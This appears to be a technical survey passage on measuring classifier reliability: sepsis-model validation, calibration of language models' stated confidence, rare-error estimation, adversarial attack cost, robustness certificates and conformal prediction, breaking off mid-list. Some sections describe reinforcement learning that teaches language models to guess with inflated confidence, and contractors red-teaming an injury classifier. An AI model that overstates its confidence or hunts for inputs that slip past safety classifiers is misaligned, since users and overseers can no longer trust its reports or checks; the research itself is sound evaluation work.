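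In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, and the score was poorly calibrated. At a threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model triggered alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so it seldom alerted doctors to sepsis they didn't already suspect.

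Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Medical Xpress (2021) also quotes the researchers as saying that the score had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, which removed the easiest predictions. This mismatch in what was being predicted resembles concept shift, and monitoring unlabelled patient data would not have exposed it.

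The result held beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between hospitals.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which was built with a different method and can be adjusted to each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. For each health system, the table shows the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases and the share of flagged patients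 who developed sepsis.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Label shift alone does not explain these differences. If the hospitals had differed only in how common sepsis was, a single threshold would have caught the same share of cases at each, and the AUC would have been the same. Local adjustment may have changed the scale of the scores, but the patients also differed. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis is probably easier to predict. At Michigan, more began later, in patients with complicated illnesses. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could not expect to catch 60% of its own cases.

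Even these results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and the alerts may have prompted some of those orders. The version tested also gives no usable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston, with the scores hidden from doctors. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they judged each patient by the highest score, counting only scores from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they instead checked each hour whether a recent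 high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were right.

Taking the highest of many scores is a form of selection, and patients who stay longer have more chances to get a high score by luck. Evaluators therefore have to use scores the way the people acting on them will. Tuttle and colleagues also note that the score is not meant as an absolute probability. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

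### How sure language models are of their answers

A language model can act as a classifier of its own answers, either by stating how likely each one is to be right or through the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Further training can change how well calibrated either number is, even when the questions stay the same.

Fine-tuning for too long on labelled examples tends to make answer probabilities overconfident. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the ECE while fine-tuning Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions and training two image classifiers. In all three, the ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. For one image classifier, the ECE was lowest at epoch 60 of 200. Stopping there would have given slightly lower accuracy, so Xie and colleagues instead save the early network and penalise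 later versions for departing from its probabilities.

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration more. Developers often train models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The reward also gives no credit for expressing doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same tendency in models that attempted far more factual questions after training.

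A different reward removes the incentive. The model states a confidence q along with its answer and receives

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which still rises with p, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer that it can be surer about.

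The formula describes the ideal model, but actual training falls short of it. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained with this reward still state only a few different values, and give the same ones to right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this to the start of training. If a model almost always outputs 95%, it is rarely rewarded for any other number. A short round of fine-tuning before the reward training, with target confidences taken from the model's own repeated attempts, improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks. Recalibrating afterwards could not have produced that separation, because if a model always outputs 95%, its recalibrated confidence is also the same for every answer. Fine-tuning can therefore improve or worsen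 stated confidence, depending on what it rewards.

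## How rare an error can be measured

If a classifier is calibrated, one in a thousand of the inputs it scores at 0.999 lacks the property it is meant to detect. Checking this takes a lot of labelled data, because a tester has to see enough errors to estimate their rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester labels n independent inputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

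(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 labelled inputs without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

Only inputs the claim covers count towards n. For a claim about scores of 0.999, these are the inputs that receive that score. If one scan in a hundred does, a hospital has to run the classifier on 300,000 scans to find 3,000 to label. For a false negative rate, only actual positives count. The classifier's error rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A classifier that errs once in 1,000 inputs has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error, and one that errs once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

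Setting an upper limit on an error rate takes fewer inputs than estimating the rate. When a tester expects k errors, the actual count typically varies by about √k, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 errors. Finding that many takes 100,000 inputs at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and ten million at 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (2026) also gives the ten million figure.

When a test finds errors, the binomial distribution gives the confidence limits on the error rate. The classifiers in Redwood's experiment missed two or three of 2,447 injurious snippets. Two misses give an estimated miss rate of 0.08% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.30%) and three give 0.12% (0.03% to 0.36%), so the intervals overlap almost entirely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.08% and 0.12%, a tester would need about 96,000 injurious snippets for each classifier. Only 2.4% of the snippets were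 injurious, so the tester would have to label almost four million snippets to find that many.

### Calibration among the highest scores

The ECE is an average over all scores, so it is a poor measure of calibration among the highest ones. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health classifier with 120 classes and an ECE of 1.58%. The classifier gave 82 wrong answers a score above 0.95, and 18 of those scored above 0.99. Whether 18 is too many depends on how many pictures scored above 0.99. If their mean score were 0.998, a calibrated classifier would make about 20 errors in 10,000 such pictures, or about 4 in 2,000.

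A direct count is better, but there are often few inputs to count. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), five language models predicted the outcomes of questions from a prediction market. One model gave only 20 predictions a confidence of 90% or more, and 14 of them were right. Its average confidence on these was about 95%, while the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 46% to 88%. The model was therefore overconfident by somewhere between 7 and 49 percentage points.

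The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, and that gap may be large only because the bin has few inputs. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, a bin of 20 inputs scored 0.95 will typically show a gap of about 0.05 by chance. Picking the largest of many gaps selects for noise, just as picking the highest of many estimates does.

Better binning cannot fully solve this. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that nobody can estimate the ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions. If every input has its own score, for example, the true frequency could jump up and down between neighbouring scores, and one label at each score would not reveal it. Their proposed measure, which compares inputs with neighbouring scores, tracked the ECE better than binning did.

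Correcting the highest scores is difficult for the same reason. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) reports simulations of forecasts of a quantity that matters only above a threshold. When very few calibration cases exceeded the threshold, a correction fitted to those cases could make the forecasts worse, including forecasts that had needed no correction.

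### Errors in the labels

Suppose 100,000 inputs score 0.999, 100 of them lack the property, and labellers are wrong 1% of the time. The labellers will wrongly mark about 999 of the 99,900 inputs that have the property as lacking it, and correctly mark about 99 of the 100 that lack it. The measured error rate will then be about 1.1%, although the true rate is 0.1%.

A labelling error rate of 1% is not unusual. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, in ten widely used test sets. *TamilEOT* (2026), a collection of telephone speech, estimates that 97.1% of its own labels are correct, so a classifier that scored much higher would be reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on one listener's judgements of 197 clips, and three of those judgements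 later turned out to be wrong.

A tester who knew the labellers' error rate exactly could correct for it. But if the 1% came from rechecking 1,000 labels, its standard error is 0.3 percentage points, three times the error rate the tester wants to measure. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead estimates the error rates from several people's labels for the same inputs. The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and that their error rate within each group, true cases and non-cases, is the same at every classifier score. Both assumptions are doubtful, since an ambiguous input can confuse several labellers and the classifier too.

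Rechecking only the inputs on which the classifier and the label disagree is often more practical. In the example there are 1,098 of these, and careful rechecking would remove the 999 false alarms. It would miss inputs on which both are wrong. These may be common in a classifier that learned from similar labels, and *Pervasive Label Errors* found that larger networks reproduced systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones did. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous labels. Leading language models of the time still failed some primary-school word problems, and the label errors had helped to hide these failures.

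Redwood's count of two misses is fragile for the same reason. A third person chose the label whenever the first two labellers disagreed, and a few wrong choices could have changed the count.

### Sampling where errors are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of labels by testing more of the inputs that are likely to cause errors. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and corrects for this by giving each error the weight p(x)/q(x):

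P(error) = E_q[ p(x)/q(x) · 1(error on x) ]

where 1(error on x) is 1 if the classifier is wrong about x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's scans come from an old scanner. The classifier is wrong on one in 1,000 of these and never on the others, so its overall error rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester labels 200,000 scans, half of them from the old scanner, and finds about 100 errors. Because old-scanner scans make up 50% of the sample but only 1% of all scans, each error is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated error rate is therefore 100 × 0.02 / 200,000, or 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about ten million scans to find as many errors.

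The estimate is unbiased only if q gives some probability to every input that can cause an error. Even then, a poorly chosen q can give a misleading estimate. Suppose the classifier is also wrong on 1 in 100,000 scans from the new scanner, which doubles the overall error rate. The sample's 100,000 scans from that scanner would contain one error on average, but 37% of the time they would contain none. In those cases, the estimate would be half the true rate, with no sign in the data that it was too low.

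Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, learned q from the errors. They made about 100,000 versions of each school mathematics problem by varying the names and numbers. A language model answered each version several times, and a majority vote decided its answer. A program started with uniform sampling, shifted q towards the names and numbers that appeared in failures, then sampled again. For one model, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls involved the fraction 2/7.

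In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. On another problem and model, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer. The reduction was larger when each vote combined more answers, because voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic failures. The estimates also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one problem, two models with more than 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

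The savings depend on failures being concentrated in a few parameter values. The tests also used problems for which a computer could check every answer. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure, so they tested the method mostly on failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, not at the 1 in 100,000 in their title.

### Reaching a rare error in stages

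Multilevel splitting turns one rare event into a series of common ones. It needs a function s(x) that measures how close an input is to causing a failure, with s(x) ≥ 0 for an actual failure. With rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

If each factor is one tenth, ten stages reach a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied this to neural networks. Their program draws 10,000 random inputs and sets the first level so that the 10% closest to failure exceed it. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Each copy then takes 1,000 small random steps, and the program rejects any that fall below the level. This spreads the copies out before the program sets the next level. If the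 running product drops below a chosen minimum, the program stops and reports zero.

One test of multilevel splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that, of 500 undesirable behaviours, 172 were possible and 328 were not. Multilevel splitting classified all 500 correctly, while plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the possible ones. A typical run of multilevel splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Where both methods found failures, their estimates agreed closely. The estimates also agreed for an image classifier with two million parameters.

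The random steps must be able to reach every region that contains failures. If some failures are surrounded by inputs that look safe according to s, the program may discard that whole region at an early stage. In theory, the method is unbiased only if sampling is perfect at every level.

The other requirement is harder to meet outside such tests. For image classifiers, Webb and colleagues assumed that a slightly altered picture keeps its original label, so a computer could calculate s without anyone labelling the new pictures. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a similar technique for measuring the reliability of their injury classifier. But a program that rewrites stories step by step would need a person or another classifier to decide whether each new version still contains an injury.

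### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling and splitting both have to find failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with methods that don't need to find any. Such estimates might be possible even when failures are too hard to find. For example, a hash function scrambles its input into a fixed-length code. Finding an input that produces a given code can be infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

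"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) when its input is a random string. Each model works as a classifier that chooses the next token from 48,262 options. The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion strings to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

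One method, recombination, splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were wrong, calculated from the mean squared errors that Wu and Hilton report.

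| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logits | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each token position treated separately | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling by a random walk through whole strings | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still typically wrong by a factor of four to seven. Recombination assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave recombination many more samples, it improved but remained less accurate than importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

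These figures also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no string that produces them. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations, which requires an assumption about how the activations are distributed. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

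### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast the worst case in a much larger one. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so each query has its own probability p of producing an unwanted answer. They converted this into

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ becomes a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest values in the test and extended it.

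Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a ψ of at least −1.5 and the top 0.1% at least −1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 1.1% and 6.6%. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a ψ of about 0, or a probability of about 37%.

In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a normal curve fitted to all the values of ψ. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal-curve forecasts. On multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities were larger, the straight-line forecasts were off by 0.05 on average.

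The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Ten points cannot show this, just as a sample of ordinary scores cannot show whether a classifier's noise is heavy-tailed. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test changes of distribution or attackers who adapt.

A tester could try the same approach on a classifier by extrapolating from the lowest logits among the true cases. But non-cases mislabelled as true cases would tend to be among those lowest logits, so a few wrong labels could determine the slope of the line.

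### Why an attacker is different

All these methods estimate the error rate on inputs from a particular distribution. That estimate can still bound the risk when selection is mild. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 inputs in a pool is a non-case with a very high score. The highest-scoring of n random inputs can only be one of these if the sample contains at least one, and the chance of that is at most n/100,000. For the best of 1,000 inputs, the risk is at most 1%. For the best of 100,000, the bound is 100%, which is useless. To guarantee a risk below 1% for the best of a million, the rate would have to be below 1 in 100 million. Showing this by the rule of three would take 300 million labelled inputs without an error.

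An input that would appear once in a trillion random samples adds almost nothing to the measured error rate, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss inputs an attacker could use, because the probability of those inputs can be below the minimum at which the program stops, or exactly zero.

Wu and Hilton discuss a possible solution, which is to choose a distribution so broad that every input has some probability. A low enough estimate would then rule out failures altogether. But if all 100-token strings from their models' vocabulary were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. An estimate would have to be reliable below that level to rule out even one bad string, and the methods they tested made large errors at 10⁻⁹.

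### The cost of finding a failure

Testers can instead measure how much time or money it takes to find a failure. In Redwood's experiment, contractors attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was. Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time spent attacking each classifier by the number of successful attacks. This is a fair way to compare classifiers, and it detected a change that the count of two or three misses could not.

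The time needed to find a failure is much weaker as an absolute measure, because it depends on who is searching and what tools they have. Contractors took 44 minutes on average to defeat the final classifier by hand (95% interval 31 to 67). With the rewriting tool they took 26 minutes, about 40% less, against the same classifier. Researchers on the team, who used different tricks, also found failures that were more blatant than those the contractors found.

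The rule of three also applies to attack time. If successes come at a steady random rate, 300 hours of attacks without a success give 95% confidence that the average time to a success is more than 100 hours. This holds only for the same attackers with the same tools. The rate is also unlikely to stay steady, because the first success often reveals a trick that makes the next one quick. For example, human players could beat the Go program KataGo once they had learned a strategy that another program discovered.

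A measured attack time is an upper limit on the time needed to make the classifier fail, since a better attacker may need less. Testers have to measure it again whenever attackers get better tools, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

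## What can be guaranteed, and on what assumptions

Unlike testing, a mathematical guarantee can rule out failures that nobody has found, as long as its assumptions hold. A robustness certificate proves that no change to an input up to a stated size will alter the classifier's answer. For ordinary uncertainty rather than attacks, conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate.

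### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a more stable one. To classify an image x, a program makes many copies of it and adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The original classifier labels each noisy copy, and the program returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Suppose there are two classes, and the original classifier assigns class A to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every image closer to x than

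R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that assign A to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, so after the shift A still receives a share of

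Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary really does change its answer just beyond R. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to the nearest error. They had to assume a flat boundary, whereas here it is the worst case.

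With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and 100,000 new ones to count its votes. They then replaced p with a lower confidence limit, chosen so that the certificate is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a lower limit of 0.99. If the limit is not above one half, the program abstains. Even a unanimous vote gives a limit of 0.99993, for the same reason as in the rule of three, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum but also obscures more of the image.

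### What a certificate leaves open

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 150,528 pixel values, each value can move by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by 4/255, the limit in the ImageNet robustness tests, gives a change of length 6.1. A slight rotation or change in contrast can also be much longer than 1.16, in which case the certificate does not cover it.

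The certified class may also be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong classifier stays wrong throughout the certified region. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius. This measure can still mislead, because a classifier that always gives the same answer certifies all its predictions at every radius, as *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) notes. If 1% of people in a screening programme are sick, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has a certified accuracy of 99% at any radius but detects none of the sick people.

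An input that somebody has already attacked can also have a certificate, so Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates give no inherent security. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. But a certificate is still useful if the attacker can only change the input by a limited amount. If a scan arrives with a certified radius of 1.16 and nobody could have changed it by more than 1, the classifier would have given the original scan the same class.

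The radius applies to the predicted class, but someone who relies on a high threshold needs to know how far an attack can raise the score. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that bounds this increase for a smoothed score, which is the average of the classifier's scores over the noisy copies. A change of length r can raise Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score by at most r/σ. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 can raise a smoothed score from 0.50 to at most 0.84, or from 0.90 to at most 0.989. If the smoothed score starts below 0.907, a change of that size cannot raise it above a threshold of 0.99. The bound does not rule out that the score was already too high before the attack.

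### How much can be certified now

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is only useful if the classifier recognises noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. Many later methods first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images. The diffusion model's mistakes produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore trained the classifier on noise that made the restored images hardest to classify. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one network, with no separate denoiser, to represent clean and noisy versions of an image in the same way.

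Another approach uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its outputs can change. A change of length r in the input moves the outputs by at most L·r. If the top two logits differ by a margin m, no change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the predicted class. With L = 1 and logits of 3 and 1, the certified radius is 1.41. The calculation is deterministic and takes one run of the network.

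Engineers keep the Lipschitz constant L at 1 by building every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs, for example by using matrices that rotate without stretching. An ordinary network may have a much larger margin and still lose it after a much smaller change to the input. As Brau and colleagues explain, a large margin is no evidence of robustness unless L is known and small, so a very high score from an ordinary network is no evidence of robustness either.

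*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. The table compares its certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of the smoothing methods.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothing, trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing, one network for clean and noisy images (2025) | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| Smoothing, denoiser and hardest noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% |
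| Lipschitz network (2026) | – | 22% | – |

At radius 1, the Lipschitz network certified 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind, but it classified only 41.0% correctly even without an attack. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best Lipschitz network certified 55.8% of the images at radius 0.42 and the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% at radius 0.5. Brau and colleagues know of no certificates of comparable size for transformers, the network design behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

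The smoothing figures are less exact than they look. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their results at radius 1 have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The same older denoising method certified 54% of images at that radius in their comparison but 41% in the other 2025 paper, which used a different classifier and different test images.

Certification by smoothing is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the thousands of noisy runs with a linear approximation of the network. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, and higher certified accuracy than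 ordinary smoothing. Its confidence limit accounts for chance in sampling from the approximate distribution but not for errors in the approximation, so its certificates also assume that the approximation is accurate.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction requires no assumption about how good the classifier is. In the split version, an engineer trains the classifier on one part of the labelled data and keeps n other cases for calibration. For each calibration case, the engineer calculates a strangeness value, which measures how badly the correct label fits the classifier's output. A simple choice is one minus the classifier's score for that label.

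To allow an error rate of α, the engineer sorts the n strangeness values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the cutoff q. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose strangeness is at most q. With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th value is 0.7. A new scan with a disease score of 0.9 gets the set {disease}, because "disease" has a strangeness of 0.1 and "healthy" has 0.9. A scan that scores 0.5 gets both labels.

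The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Ignoring ties, the new case's strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is therefore among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1), and we chose k to make this at least 1 − α. A poor classifier has the same guarantee as a good one but produces larger sets.

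If k exceeds n, no such calibration value exists, so the method must set q to infinity and include every label. Avoiding this requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 99.9% guarantee therefore needs at least 999 calibration cases. With 998, k is 999 and every set contains all the labels.

With exactly 999 cases, the cutoff is the largest strangeness value in the sample, so a single wrong label can make almost every set useless. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. About 37% of samples of this size give an actual error rate above 0.1%, and 5% give one above 0.3%. (These figures assume no ties. The 0.3% is the rule of three again, since the error rate is the chance that a new case is stranger than all 999.)

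### Averages and individual inputs

Coverage is the rate at which the prediction sets contain the correct label, and the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs. A 99% guarantee can hold even if every set for the top-scoring 1% of inputs omits the correct label, provided the other sets contain it. Ensuring 99% coverage within that top 1% from the overall average alone would require an overall guarantee of 99.99%, which needs 9,999 calibration cases.

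Prediction sets with a single label can be wrong more often than prediction sets overall. A set that contains both possible labels, "disease" and "healthy", is never wrong, so all the errors fall among the other sets. If 60% of scans get both labels and the overall error rate is 10%, a quarter of the remaining sets are wrong.

A better way to get a guarantee for high-scoring inputs is to calibrate on them separately. If an engineer fixes a threshold in advance and uses only calibration cases that score above it, the guarantee applies to new inputs above the threshold. It doesn't apply to the top scorer in a batch, because a top scorer is not exchangeable with ordinary calibration cases. A chemist who always picks the top compound from a batch of 1,000 could calibrate on the top compounds from earlier batches, but a 99.9% guarantee would require 999 such batches, each with a laboratory result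 for its top compound.

No method can guarantee coverage for each individual input under every possible distribution of continuous data and still give informative sets. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for one particular scan, and a second population were identical except that scans almost indistinguishable from this one had the opposite label. A calibration sample would almost never include such a scan, so the method would receive the same data for both populations and return the same set. To include the correct label 90% of the time in both, it would have to include both labels at least 80% of the time. Avoiding this requires a strong assumption, such as a known limit on how quickly the chance of disease can change between similar scans.

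### Reweighting and its limits

If only the mix of inputs changes, weighted conformal prediction can restore average coverage. It gives the calibration cases the same importance weights as in recalibration and finds the cutoff from the weighted strangeness values. The new input also gets a weight, but since its label is unknown, the method treats its strangeness as infinite when it computes the cutoff. If the new input accounts for more than a share α of the total weight, the prediction set contains every label.

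This lets us calculate how much selection a guarantee can withstand. If someone keeps only the top 1% of a pool by score, the selected inputs have a weight of 100 and all others have zero. Among 10,000 calibration cases, about 100 are in the top 1%, so the weights add up to about 10,000. A new input with a weight of 100 then makes up 0.99% of the total. A 99% guarantee is just possible, but a 99.9% guarantee gives uselessly large prediction sets. A 99.9% guarantee would need about 99,900 calibration cases, or about 999 million if only the top millionth were kept. In general, a selection that moves the distribution by K nats needs roughly e^K/α calibration cases, where α is the allowed error rate.

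### When the model chooses the next inputs

In design problems, the inputs also depend on the training data. A protein engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on them and uses its predictions to choose what to make next. This tends to select proteins whose predictions are too high, so the same measurements give a biased estimate of the model's error on the chosen proteins.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The distribution of new inputs may depend on the training data in any way, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter, but the relationship between input and label must stay the same. The property is now a number, such as a protein's brightness, so the prediction set is usually an interval. To build a 90% interval for a designed protein, their method tests one possible brightness y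 at a time:

1. Add the designed protein to the data as if its brightness were y.
2. Leave out one protein, train the model on the rest, and record the error of its prediction for the protein left out.
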